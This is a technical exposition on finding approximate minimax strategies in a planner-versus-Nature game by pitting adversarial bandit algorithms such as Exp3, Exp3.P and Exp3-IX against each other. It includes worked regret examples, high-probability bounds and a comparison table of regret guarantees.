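$$\frac{D_T+N_T}{T}=\max_k R(k,\hat q)-\min_s R(\hat p,s)=\text{gap}(\hat p,\hat q).$$

The duality gap of the average strategies equals the sum of the realised regrets divided by $T$. Computing the regrets requires the matrix, but a theorem about the algorithms can bound them without it. If the regrets $D_T$ and $N_T$ are at most $D$ and $N$, the gap is at most $\varepsilon=(D+N)/T$, so the average strategies form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. With two no-regret learners, $\varepsilon$ tends to zero as $T$ grows.

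The guarantee of the recommended mixture is $\min_s R(\hat p,s)=\bar r-N_T/T$, so it depends directly on Nature's regret $N_T$. The decision maker's algorithm may perform well in every round and still produce a poor recommendation, because Nature played poorly and never exploited the mixture's weaknesses.

The derivation proves the hard half of von Neumann's theorem without assuming the theorem. The lowest ceiling is at most $\max_k R(k,\hat q)$ and the highest guarantee is at least $\min_s R(\hat p,s)$, so the ceiling exceeds the guarantee by at most the gap, which low-regret learners can make arbitrarily small.

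The idea has a long history. James Hannan (1957), in *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Repeated Play*, was among the first to construct a player whose average regret vanishes, and game theorists still call such players Hannan-consistent. His method required the whole matrix in advance, as Freund and Schapire (1996) remark in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*. Their own algorithm keeps a weight for each row and lowers the weight of rows that do badly. They pit it against an opponent who always replies with the worst column, and show that the average of its mixtures comes within

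$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{T}}+\frac{\ln K}{T}$$

of the value of the game, where $K$ is the number of rows. They develop the same approach in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). Their learner sees what every row would have earned in each round, and their opponent has to find the worst column for the current mixture. In the power-system example this would take 59,049 rewards per round for the learner alone. Auer and colleagues removed the first requirement by constructing Hannan-consistent learners that see only their own payoff. Giving Nature such a learner too removes the second.

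### Six rounds by hand

In the following invented sequence, the decision maker plays A twice, B three times and C once. The right-hand columns show what each policy would have earned against the scenario that was played, and what the policy that was played would have earned in each scenario.

| Round | Policy | Scenario | Reward | With A | With B | With C | In scenario 1 | In scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
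| 1 | A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | C | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | B | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The best single policy was B, with a total of 3.4, so the decision maker's regret is 0.2. The best single scenario for Nature was scenario 1, which would have held the total to 2.5, so Nature's regret is 0.7. The two regrets add up to 0.9, and dividing by 6 gives 0.15.

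The average strategies should have the same gap. Nature played scenario 1 in a third of the rounds, and B earns the most against that mixture, $0.1/3+1.6/3\approx0.567$. The decision maker's frequencies of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 guarantee a reward of $2.5/6\approx0.417$, which is what they earn in scenario 1. The gap is therefore 0.15. Since the value of the game is 0.5, the decision maker's exploitability is about 0.083 and Nature's is about 0.067.

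Pairing the same actions differently, with both plays of A against scenario 1 and all other plays against scenario 2, raises the total reward to 4.6. The decision maker's regret becomes $3.4-4.6=-1.2$ and Nature's becomes $4.6-2.5=2.1$. Their sum is still 0.9, and the gap is still 0.15.

### Why the payoffs must sum to zero

The frequencies $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ do not record which policy met which scenario. This does not matter in a zero-sum game, because the two sides' payoffs sum to the same constant for every pairing, so the payoffs received drop out when the two regrets are added. If Nature were a real fuel supplier with its own profits, the sum would depend on the pairing, the payoffs would not drop out, and the frequencies could be far from any equilibrium. A planner's simulation meets the constant-sum condition by construction. Bandit algorithms usually expect rewards between 0 and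 1, so the program gives the decision maker $r$ and Nature $1-r$, and the constant 1 also cancels.

The cancellation is also why low Nash regret for both players does not guarantee an approximate equilibrium. Suppose the decision maker plays A in every round and Nature plays scenario 1 with probability 3/7. The average reward is 0.5, the value of the game, so both players have zero Nash regret. But the decision maker's average strategy is A alone, which has an exploitability of 0.3. Nature's ordinary regret is also 0.3 per round, because Nature could have held the reward to 0.2 by always playing scenario 2.

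This matters because Nash regret can now be far below the $\sqrt T$ typical of adversarial bandits. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm whose Nash regret grows only like $\log^2 T$ in any fixed game, provided that the learner sees the opponent's action as well as the payoff. The bound holds even if the opponent knows the learner's current mixture. If the opponent always answered that mixture with the scenario that is worst for it, the bound would also give a guarantee for the average mixture. Finding that scenario requires the mixture's expected reward in all 19,683 scenarios.

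### An opponent that reacts

When two algorithms play each other, the payoffs each one faces depend on earlier play. The scenario in round 100, for example, depends on the rewards from the previous 99 rounds, which depend on the policies drawn in those rounds. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) defines an adaptive adversary as one that can choose each action based on the whole history, including the learner's past actions. Each learner's regret bound must hold against such an adversary.

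Auer and colleagues prove their main theorems for rewards that are fixed before play begins. To apply these theorems to games, they need to extend them to an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm and its earlier draws. They say that all their results still hold in this setting, but leave the reader to check this, calling it an "easy but lengthy task". Audibert and Bubeck later derived bounds that explicitly cover opponents who react to the learner's earlier draws.

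When the opponent reacts, regret no longer measures how much the decision maker would have gained by playing differently. If the decision maker had played B in all six rounds above, Nature would have seen other rewards and might have chosen other scenarios. This doesn't affect the proof, because it uses only the scenarios that Nature actually played, which are the ones in $\hat q$.

However, nature must not see the learner's current draw. If it did, it could hold the reward in every round to at most 0.4, the worst-case reward of policy C. The best fixed policy in hindsight earns at least the value of the game, 0.5 per round, so any learner would have a regret of at least $0.1\,T$. A program can prevent this by drawing both actions before revealing either.

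### One run or the average of many

The identity between regret and gap holds in each individual run, so to bound the gap of the strategies a planner actually obtains, a theorem must bound the realised regrets, either with high probability or at least on average. A bound on pseudo-regret does not bound realised regret in either sense.

Bounds on the two pseudo-regrets limit the duality gap of $\mathbb{E}[\hat p]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\hat q]$, the average strategies averaged again over all possible runs. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gap equals the sum of the two pseudo-regrets divided by $T$.

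Both players can have zero pseudo-regret even when no single run produces an approximate equilibrium. Suppose the decision maker's algorithm tosses a coin before round 1 and then plays A throughout after heads and B throughout after tails, while Nature draws scenario 1 with probability 3/7 in every round. The decision maker earns 0.5 on average, which is the most any policy can earn against this Nature, so its pseudo-regret is zero. Averaged over the coin toss, the reward is 0.5 in either scenario, so Nature's pseudo-regret is zero too. The strategies averaged over runs are exactly the equilibrium, but each run ends with a recommendation of A alone or B alone, which has an exploitability of 0.3 or 0.4.

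The duality gap is a convex function of the pair of strategies. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses this property to bound the gap of the averaged strategies by the average gap of the individual rounds. Convexity also implies that, in general, the gap of the strategies averaged over runs is at most the average gap of the runs. A small pseudo-regret bounds only the gap of the averaged strategies, but the planner needs a bound on the average gap.

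The distinction disappears or shrinks in easier settings. If the rewards are fixed in advance, the best action is not random, so expected regret and pseudo-regret are equal, as Audibert and Bubeck observe. A pseudo-regret bound that holds for every fixed sequence therefore also bounds the expected regret against any opponent who ignores the learner's play. If the opponent draws each round's rewards independently of all earlier rounds, the two quantities differ by at most $\sqrt{T\ln K/2}$. With three policies and 10,000 rounds, that is about 74, or 0.007 per round. In self-play the opponent reacts to the learner's play, so neither result applies.

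Exp3, the basic adversarial bandit algorithm, has a mild form of the coin tosser's fault. It estimates the reward of a rarely played action by dividing the observed reward by a small probability, so these estimates vary widely. Auer and colleagues calculate that the variance of its total reward is about $T^{3/2}$, so the regret of a single run might be as large as $T^{3/4}$ although the average over runs is of order $\sqrt T$. O'Donoghue and colleagues cite a textbook exercise with a worse result, a variance proportional to $T^2$. Deviations then grow in proportion to $T$, and the average regret per round in a single run need not vanish.

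Auer and colleagues designed Exp3.P to remove this fault. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its realised regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT/\delta)}$. If the decision maker and Nature both use it, each bound fails with probability at most $\delta$, so both hold with probability at least $1-2\delta$, and the proof then applies to that particular run. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, rely on the same conclusion for two adversarial bandits playing each other, with an error that falls like $1/\sqrt T$. The conclusion covers only the average strategies, and the learners' last-round probabilities may be far from equilibrium.

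### Noisy simulators

So far a query has returned $R(k,s)$ itself. A simulator with random weather returns a noisy sample, and the regret bound then concerns the samples. It compares the learner's total with the sampled rewards that the best policy would have produced, whereas the gap depends on the true averages. One further step connects them. For a single policy, the sampled rewards and their averages differ in total by a sum of $T$ random errors, each with mean zero given the past. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound on such sums, shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$ no policy's sampled total falls short of its true total by more than

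$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln(K/\delta)} .$$

The same holds for Nature with $S$ in place of $K$. The bound on the gap therefore grows by the sum of these two terms divided by $T$, and the overall failure probability rises from $2\delta$ to at most $4\delta$.

With 59,049 policies, 19,683 scenarios, a million rounds and $\delta=0.01$, the two noise terms are about 2,790 and 2,690. Divided by the number of rounds, they add only 0.0055 to the gap. The noise terms contain the square root of a logarithm, which is much smaller than the square root of the number of actions in Exp3.P's bound.

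The payoffs cancel exactly only if both learners receive the same sample. If the program runs the simulator once for each learner, the two average rewards differ slightly. The difference is again a sum of mean-zero errors divided by $T$, so it shrinks at the same rate, but the planner needs twice as many simulator runs.

### A learner facing a weak opponent

The proof requires both players to have low regret. O'Donoghue and colleagues show what happens when only one does. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the opponent plays rock and paper with probability 0.2 each and scissors with probability 0.6. Exp3 then moves towards playing rock every time, which wins 0.4 per round on average, while the equilibrium strategy of playing each move one third of the time averages zero. Moving towards rock is the right way to reduce regret, but an opponent who switched to paper would beat the learner in every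 round until it adapted.

The three-policy example behaves the same way. If Nature keeps tossing a fair coin, the decision maker's learner settles on A, which earns 0.55. The learner's regret per round goes to zero, but Nature's stays at $0.55-0.2=0.35$. The gap also stays at 0.35.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also measured the effect in random games with ten actions and five outcomes. Nature drew outcomes from a mixture that changed at random every 50 rounds, and each algorithm played 1,000 rounds with each of 100 random seeds. Exp3 earned an average of 1.09 per round and received a negative reward 9.0% of the time. K-learning, which estimates the matrix from the observed outcomes and plays cautiously against all of them, earned 0.94 per round but received a negative reward only 0.7% of the time. Against an opponent who always chose the worst outcome for the current mixture, the average fell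 to 0.18 for Exp3 and 0.42 for K-learning. The comparison somewhat favours K-learning because it uses the opponent's actions and Exp3 does not.

Whether exploiting a weak opponent is a fault depends on the purpose. Freund and Schapire count it as an advantage over the minimax strategy that a learner can do better than the value of the game when the environment is not truly hostile. That is right for someone who collects rewards in every round. A planner collects nothing during the simulations and wants a mixture that holds up in every scenario afterwards. Running one bandit algorithm on scenarios drawn from historical records or a forecast would instead find the policy with the best average reward over those draws.

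## How Exp3 and Exp3.P learn from one payoff at a time

Both players in the simulation use the payoffs they have received so far to make their next choice, and they have to choose at random. An opponent who can predict the choice can give it a loss of 1 and some other action a loss of 0. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) shows that for every deterministic learner, some sequence of losses of this kind produces a regret of at least $T/2$. Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", draws each action with a probability that grows exponentially with an estimate of what the action would have earned so far. Exp3.P changes the estimate so that the regret is also small in a single run. The decision maker runs the algorithm on its $K$ policies, and Nature runs a second copy on its $S$ scenarios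 with the payoff $1-r$ in place of $r$.

### Exponential weights when every payoff is visible

Exp3 builds on Hedge, Freund and Schapire's method for a learner who sees what every action would have earned in each round. The learner gives policy $k$ the weight

$$w_t(k)=\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{\tau<t}R(k,s_\tau)\Big)$$

and plays it with probability $w_t(k)/\sum_j w_t(j)$. The learning rate $\eta>0$ sets how strongly past rewards influence the next choice. Suppose that $\eta=0.1$ and Nature plays scenario 1 in the first round, so that the three policies of the example earn 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. The weights become $e^{0.09}$, $e^{0.01}$ and $e^{0.04}$, and the probabilities move from one third each to 0.348, 0.321 and 0.331. Later on, a policy whose total is 10 higher than another's is $e\approx2.72$ times as likely. With a high learning rate the learner follows the current leader closely and becomes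 predictable. With a low one it takes a long time to drop bad policies.

*Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) bounds the regret of Hedge by $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$ for a suitable learning rate. With the planner's 59,049 policies and a million rounds, the bound is about 4,700, or 0.0047 per round. It is this small because it depends on the number of policies only through the logarithm. But Hedge needs a simulator run for every policy in every round.

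### Estimating the payoffs that nobody saw

With one run per round, the learner knows only the reward $r_t$ of the policy it played. Exp3 fills in the rest of the column with the estimate

$$\hat r_t(k)=\begin{cases} r_t/p_t(k) & \text{if } k=k_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p_t(k)$ is the probability with which the learner plays policy $k$ in round $t$. Dividing by the probability makes up for how seldom the learner plays a policy. A policy with a probability of one tenth gets ten times the credit when its turn comes. This technique is importance weighting, and it gives the right answer on average over the learner's own draw:

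$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(k)\big]=p_t(k)\cdot\frac{R(k,s_t)}{p_t(k)}+\big(1-p_t(k)\big)\cdot 0=R(k,s_t).$$

In the first round of the example, each policy has probability 1/3 and Nature plays scenario 1. The estimates for A, B and C are (2.7, 0, 0) if the learner draws A, (0, 0.3, 0) if it draws B and (0, 0, 1.2) if it draws C. Their average is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), the true payoff column for scenario 1. The average equals the true column however Nature picks the scenario, as long as it picks without seeing the current draw.

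The drawback is the estimate's variance, which equals $R(k,s_t)^2\,(1/p_t(k)-1)$. For a reward of 0.9, the standard deviation is 1.3 when the policy is chosen with probability 1/3, and 9.0 when it is chosen with probability 0.01.

### The Exp3 algorithm

Without a lower limit on the probabilities, the estimates could become arbitrarily large. Auer and colleagues therefore let the learner choose a policy uniformly at random in a share $\gamma$ of the rounds. Every policy then keeps a probability of at least $\gamma/K$, and no estimate exceeds $K/\gamma$. The uniform draws also keep the learner from missing a policy that earns little at first and a lot later. The learning rate is $\eta=\gamma/K$.

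Exp3 starts with a weight of 1 for every policy and repeats the following steps in each round $t$:

1. Compute the probabilities $p_t(k)=(1-\gamma)\,w_t(k)/\sum_j w_t(j)+\gamma/K$.
2. Draw a policy $k_t$ from them.
3. Receive the reward $r_t$, between 0 and 1.
4. Set $\hat r_t(k_t)=r_t/p_t(k_t)$.
5. Multiply the weight of $k_t$ by $\exp\big(\gamma\,\hat r_t(k_t)/K\big)$ and leave the other weights alone.

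Suppose $\gamma=0.3$ in the example. The weights start equal, so each policy has probability 1/3. If the learner draws A against scenario 1, it receives 0.9, and the estimate is $0.9/(1/3)=2.7$. A's weight becomes $e^{0.1\times2.7}=e^{0.27}\approx1.310$, and the sum of the weights becomes 3.310. A's new probability is $0.7\times1.310/3.310+0.1\approx0.377$, and B and C have about 0.311 each. If the learner then draws B against scenario 2 and receives 0.8, the estimate is $0.8/0.311\approx2.57$. This is close to A's 2.7 despite the smaller payoff, because B's probability was below 1/3. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.355, 0.351 and 0.294.

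Only one weight changes per round, but recomputing all the probabilities takes time proportional to $K$. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) gives algorithms that avoid most of this work without worsening the regret bound. One keeps the weights in a binary tree and takes on the order of $\log K$ steps per round, while others take a constant expected number of steps. This helps when the reward is a short formula, as in Liu and Teytaud's test problem. If each simulation takes an hour, the time spent updating probabilities is negligible.

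### Why the expected regret is small

The proof by Auer and colleagues bounds the sum of the weights, $W_t=\sum_k w_t(k)$, from above and below. The upper bound holds because the sum grows quickly only if the learner earns a lot, and the lower bound holds because the sum is at least as large as the weight of the best policy.

Because no estimate exceeds $K/\gamma$, the exponent in step 5 is at most 1, and the inequality $e^x\le1+x+(e-2)x^2$ applies. The weighted sum of the estimates, $\sum_k p_t(k)\,\hat r_t(k)$, is simply $r_t$. The weighted sum of their squares is at most $\sum_k\hat r_t(k)$, because one factor of $1/p_t(k)$ cancels against the weight. Taking logarithms and adding up the rounds gives

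$$\ln\frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1}\le\frac{\gamma/K}{1-\gamma}\sum_t r_t+\frac{(e-2)(\gamma/K)^2}{1-\gamma}\sum_t\sum_k\hat r_t(k).$$

For any single policy $j$, the final sum of weights is at least $j$'s own weight, so

$$\ln\frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1}\ge\frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_t\hat r_t(j)-\ln K .$$

Together, the two inequalities show that in every run

$$\sum_t r_t\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\sum_t\hat r_t(j)-\frac{K\ln K}{\gamma}-(e-2)\frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_t\sum_k\hat r_t(k).$$

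The last step is to take expectations, which replaces each estimate with the true reward. If $G$ is the total of the best policy, the $K$ policies together have a total of at most $KG$, and the expected regret is at most

$$(e-1)\,\gamma\,G+\frac{K\ln K}{\gamma}.$$

A larger $\gamma$ means more random play and noisier weights, and a smaller one means slower learning. Since $G\le T$, the choice $\gamma=\sqrt{K\ln K/((e-1)T)}$ balances the two terms and gives

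$$2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{TK\ln K}\;\le\;2.63\,\sqrt{TK\ln K}.$$

With three policies and 10,000 rounds, $\gamma$ is about 0.014 and the bound is about 477, or 0.048 per round.

The cancellation in the squares is essential. A policy with a small probability produces huge estimates, but its weight in the sum is equally small. The 1995 paper fed the estimates into Hedge as a ready-made subroutine and relied on a bound for inputs between 0 and 1. Its regret bound grows like $T^{2/3}$ and is about 1,645 for the same three policies and 10,000 rounds.

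Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that Exp3 can do without the random draws if the weights depend on losses, $1-r$, instead of rewards. In the reward version, playing a policy can only raise its weight. In the first round above, for example, Nature's copy of Exp3 receives only 0.1 for scenario 1, its worse choice, yet with $\gamma=0.3$ the probability of scenario 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.505. In the loss version, playing a policy can only lower its weight, so the learner shifts towards policies it has played less and shifts back as soon as these turn out to lose more. The estimates also need no upper limit, because $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$ holds for every $x\ge0$. The bound improves to $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$, or about 257 in the example, but it applies to pseudo-regret.

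### Why one run can still go badly

The inequality that holds in every run compares the learner's reward with the best policy's estimated total, but the planner cares about the true total. The two totals are equal in expectation but can differ greatly in a single run.

Suppose a policy would earn 1 in each of 100 rounds, for a true total of 100, and the learner plays it with probability 0.01 in each round. With probability $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$, the learner never plays it and the estimated total is 0. With about the same probability, the learner plays it once and the estimate is exactly 100. In the remaining runs, the estimate is 200 or more. The estimate is correct on average, but in more than a third of the runs the learner gets no evidence that the policy is good and continues to neglect it.

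The random draws limit the damage, but not enough. Each one can reduce the reward by up to 1, so $\gamma$ can be at most of order $1/\sqrt T$ if the regret is to stay of order $\sqrt T$. Ignoring $K$, the smallest probabilities are then also of order $1/\sqrt T$, and each estimate can have a variance of order $\sqrt T$. Over $T$ rounds these variances can add up to order $T^{3/2}$, which gives a standard deviation of order $T^{3/4}$, so the regret in a single run can also be of order $T^{3/4}$. For a million rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is about 31,600, while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

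### Exp3.P and its bonus

Exp3.P deals with the dangerous kind of error, an estimate that is too low, by adding a bonus to every estimate in every round. In Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's formulation the new estimate is

$$\tilde r_t(k)=\hat r_t(k)+\frac{\beta}{p_t(k)} .$$

The less likely a policy is to be drawn, the larger its bonus. With $\beta=0.01$, the neglected policy in the example above gets a bonus of 1 per round, so even in runs that never draw it, its estimated total after 100 rounds equals its true total of 100. If a policy's probability falls below $\beta$, its bonus is more than 1 per round even when it isn't played. This exceeds the maximum payoff, so its score rises until the learner tries it again.

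The size of the bonus follows from a short calculation. Consider the exponential of $\beta$ times the amount by which the true total exceeds the estimated total. In each round this quantity is multiplied by a random factor, which the inequality $e^x\le1+x+x^2$ bounds from above. On average the linear term vanishes, because the estimate without the bonus is unbiased. The quadratic term contributes a factor of at most $1+\beta^2/p_t(k)$, and the bonus contributes a factor of $e^{-\beta^2/p_t(k)}$, which outweighs it. So the quantity never grows on average, and its expectation stays at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds $K/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/K$. Counting all $K$ policies, the following holds for every $k$ at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

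$$\sum_t R(k,s_t)\;\le\;\sum_t\tilde r_t(k)+\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{\beta}.$$

With this constant added, the estimated totals are therefore upper confidence bounds on the true totals. A learner that earns nearly as much as the highest estimated total also earns nearly as much as the best policy would have.

The algorithm has three parameters, $\beta$, $\eta$ and $\gamma$. It starts with equal weights and repeats these steps:

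1. Draw $k_t$ from the probabilities $p_t(k)=(1-\gamma)\,w_t(k)/\sum_j w_t(j)+\gamma/K$.
2. Receive $r_t$ and set $\tilde r_t(k_t)=(r_t+\beta)/p_t(k_t)$.
3. Set $\tilde r_t(k)=\beta/p_t(k)$ for every other policy.
4. Multiply every weight $w_t(k)$ by $\exp\big(\eta\,\tilde r_t(k)\big)$.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi choose

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{TK}},\qquad \eta=0.95\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{TK}},\qquad \gamma=1.05\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}},$$

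and prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret is at most

$$5.15\,\sqrt{TK\ln(K/\delta)} .$$

The constant comes from five sources of regret, which the proof bounds separately. The bonuses inflate the estimates by $\beta KT$, and the confidence bound adds $\ln(K/\delta)/\beta$. The random draws add $\gamma T$, the noise in the weights adds $(1+\beta)\eta KT$, and starting from equal weights adds $\ln K/\eta$. With the chosen parameters, these terms are at most 1, 1, 1.05, 1.045 and 1.053 times $\sqrt{TK\ln(K/\delta)}$, and the factors add up to 5.148.

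The original Exp3.P differs in its details. Auer and colleagues use the bonus $\alpha/(p_t(k)\sqrt{KT})$ with $\alpha=2\sqrt{\ln(KT/\delta)}$, the learning rate $\gamma/(3K)$, and $\gamma=2\sqrt{3K\ln K/(5T)}$, or 3/5 if that is smaller. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is then at most

$$4\sqrt{KT\ln\frac{KT}{\delta}}+4\sqrt{\tfrac53KT\ln K}+8\ln\frac{KT}{\delta}.$$

For three policies, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.01$, this is about 3,730, or 0.37 per round. The 2012 form gives about 2,130, or 0.21 per round. The original bonus is about three times the size of the 2012 bonus, partly because its confidence bound contains $\ln(KT/\delta)$ instead of $\ln(K/\delta)$. Both regret bounds are several times the bound of 477 on Exp3's expected regret because they apply to the run that actually took place.

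If the planner sets $\beta=\sqrt{\ln K/(TK)}$, the algorithm no longer depends on $\delta$, and a single run satisfies

$$5.15\sqrt{TK\ln K}+\sqrt{\frac{TK}{\ln K}}\,\ln\frac1\delta$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any $\delta$. Averaging over all values of $\delta$ bounds the expected regret by $5.15\sqrt{TK\ln K}+\sqrt{TK/\ln K}$, which is about 1,100 in the example. Unlike the bounds for Exp3, this one limits the true expected regret even against an opponent who reacts to earlier draws.

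### Variants that explore less or drop the logarithm

The random draws in Exp3.P lower the learner's payoff when most policies are bad, because the learner keeps trying all of them at a fixed rate until the end. In self-play, the draws also put some weight on every policy in the average strategy. Researchers long thought the draws were unavoidable. Farina's (2024) lecture notes, *Learning in games*, still present them as the addition that turns guarantees in expectation into high-probability guarantees.

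Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, proves that high-probability bounds do not need them. His algorithm, Exp3-IX, runs exponential weights on losses $\ell=1-r$ and changes only the denominator of the estimate:

$$\tilde\ell_t(k_t)=\frac{\ell_t}{p_t(k_t)+\gamma}.$$

A loss of 0.5 on a policy with probability 0.01 would normally produce an estimate of 50. With $\gamma=0.05$ the estimate is 8.3, and no estimate can exceed $1/\gamma=20$. The estimates are slightly too low on average, and a loss that is too low has the same effect as a reward that is too high, so rarely played policies again look better than they are. "IX" stands for implicit exploration, which Neu and three co-authors had introduced a year earlier for learners who also observe some actions they did not play. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes it as "merely pretending to explore". Unlike explicit exploration, it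 biases the loss estimates and not the choice of actions.

With $\eta=2\gamma=\sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$, the regret of Exp3-IX is at most

$$2\sqrt{2KT\ln K}+\Big(\sqrt{\frac{2KT}{\ln K}}+1\Big)\ln\frac2\delta$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any $\delta$. If the parameters may depend on $\delta$, Neu gives the bound as $2\sqrt{2TK\ln(K/\delta)}$, which replaces the constant 5.15 with about 2.83. The improvement is largest when there are many policies. With three policies, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.01$, the version that works for any $\delta$ gives 1,757, slightly more than the 1,696 of the corresponding Exp3.P bound. With 59,049 policies it is 37% lower.

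Neu also compared the algorithms on a problem with ten actions and a million rounds. Eight actions had an average loss of 0.5 and one had 0.4. The tenth averaged 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, so the learner had to detect the change. He ran each algorithm 50 times at each of many learning rates, from a hundredth of the rate that theory recommends to a hundred times that rate. Exp3-IX had much lower regret than Exp3.P and adapted to the change far more reliably than Exp3. The losses were independent random draws, so the experiment shows how much forced exploration increases regret but does not test the algorithms against an opponent that learns. Neu observed that Exp3-IX tried every action about $\sqrt T$ times, although the algorithm does not require it.

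*Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits* (Audibert and Bubeck, 2009) replaces the exponential function in Exp3 with a general increasing function $\psi$. Its algorithm, the Implicitly Normalized Forecaster (INF), plays policy $k$ with probability $\psi(\hat G(k)-C)$, where $\hat G(k)$ is the policy's estimated total and $C$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An exponential $\psi$ plus a constant gives Exp3. A suitable power function removes the logarithm from the bound, giving pseudo-regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$. With an early constant of 15, however, this bound is smaller than Exp3's $2.63\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ only for more than $10^{14}$ policies.

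Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, found much better constants for a member of the same family. Tsallis-INF works with estimated total losses $\hat L(k)$ and plays policy $k$ with probability

$$p_t(k)=\frac{4}{\big(\eta_t(\hat L(k)-x)\big)^2},$$

where a few steps of Newton's method find the $x$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula reduces the probability of bad policies much more slowly than an exponential does. Suppose that one policy has a probability close to 1 and that another policy's estimated loss, multiplied by $\eta_t$, is 18 higher. The second policy keeps a probability of about 0.01, where exponential weights with the same learning rate would leave about 15 billionths. Its estimates therefore vary less. With $\eta_t=2/\sqrt t$ the pseudo-regret is at most $4\sqrt{KT}+1$. A less noisy estimate lowers this to $2\sqrt{KT}+10K\ln T+16$, but with 59,049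 policies the middle term is the larger one until $T$ reaches about 600 million.

The following table gives each leading term as a multiple of $\sqrt{KT}$ for the planner's 59,049 policies, with $\delta=0.01$ where the bound contains it.

| Algorithm | What the bound limits | Leading term | Multiple of $\sqrt{KT}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 with random draws (Auer and colleagues) | Expected regret, rewards fixed in advance | $2.63\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ | 8.7 |
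| Exp3 on losses (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi) | Pseudo-regret | $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ | 4.7 |
| Tsallis-INF (Zimmert and Seldin) | Pseudo-regret | $4\sqrt{KT}$ | 4.0 |
| Exp3.P (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi) | Regret of a single run | $5.15\sqrt{KT\ln(K/\delta)}$ | 20.3 |
| Exp3-IX (Neu) | Regret of a single run | $2\sqrt{2KT\ln(K/\delta)}$ | 11.2 |

For the planner, whether a bound covers a single run or only the average matters more than the logarithmic factor. Tsallis-INF has a small constant but no guarantee for a single run, and that gap may be hard to close. Zimmert and Seldin designed the algorithm to be optimal both against adversaries and when each action's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They cite a proof that no algorithm with optimal pseudo-regret in the easier, fixed-distribution case can also have the optimal high-probability bound against an adversary. Of the algorithms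 in the table, Exp3-IX has the best guarantee for a single run. It also changes only one weight per round, while the bonus in Exp3.P changes all of them.

### What no bandit learner can avoid

The factor $\sqrt K$ stays in every one of these bounds, and no cleverer algorithm can remove it. Auer and colleagues prove that for any learner, any $K\ge2$ and any $T$, there are rewards for which the expected regret is at least

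$$\frac1{20}\min\{\sqrt{KT},\,T\}.$$

The proof works even with an opponent that sets payoffs at random. Every action gives a payoff of 1 or 0 with equal probability, except for one hidden action whose chance of giving 1 is higher by about $\sqrt{K/T}$. The learner plays at least one of the $K$ actions no more than $T/K$ times. Telling a coin with that small a bias from a fair one takes on the order of $T/K$ tosses, so the learner cannot rule out that this neglected action is the good one. A learner who misses the good action loses about $\sqrt{K/T}$ per round, or about $\sqrt{KT}$ over $T$ rounds.

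Hedge, which sees every policy's payoff in each round, has a regret bound of $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$. For a learner that sees only the payoff of the policy it plays, the worst-case lower bound grows as $\sqrt{KT}$. With 59,049 policies, $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ is 4.7 and $\sqrt K$ is 243. A learner may do better than this worst case when its opponent is another copy of the same program.

### Run length and reward scale

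All the parameter formulas contain $T$, so the planner has to fix the number of rounds before starting. This works well when the budget is a set number of simulator runs, but it is awkward when the planner wants to extend a run that has not settled. Auer and colleagues' Exp3.P.1 handles this by running Exp3.P in stages. Each stage starts again from equal weights, lasts twice as long as the one before, and gets a smaller share of the failure probability. The total regret is at most the sum of the stages' regrets, because no single policy can beat the best policy of each stage. This sum still grows like $\sqrt T$, with a constant that can be about 3.4 times larger.

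A learning rate that shrinks over time weakens the bound less and lets the learner keep everything it has learned. If round $t$ uses $\eta_t=\sqrt{\ln K/(tK)}$, Exp3's regret bound for losses rises only from $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$ to $2\sqrt{TK\ln K}$. Neu proves a similar result for Exp3-IX, whose leading term becomes $4\sqrt{KT\ln K}$. Tsallis-INF can be run without knowing $T$.

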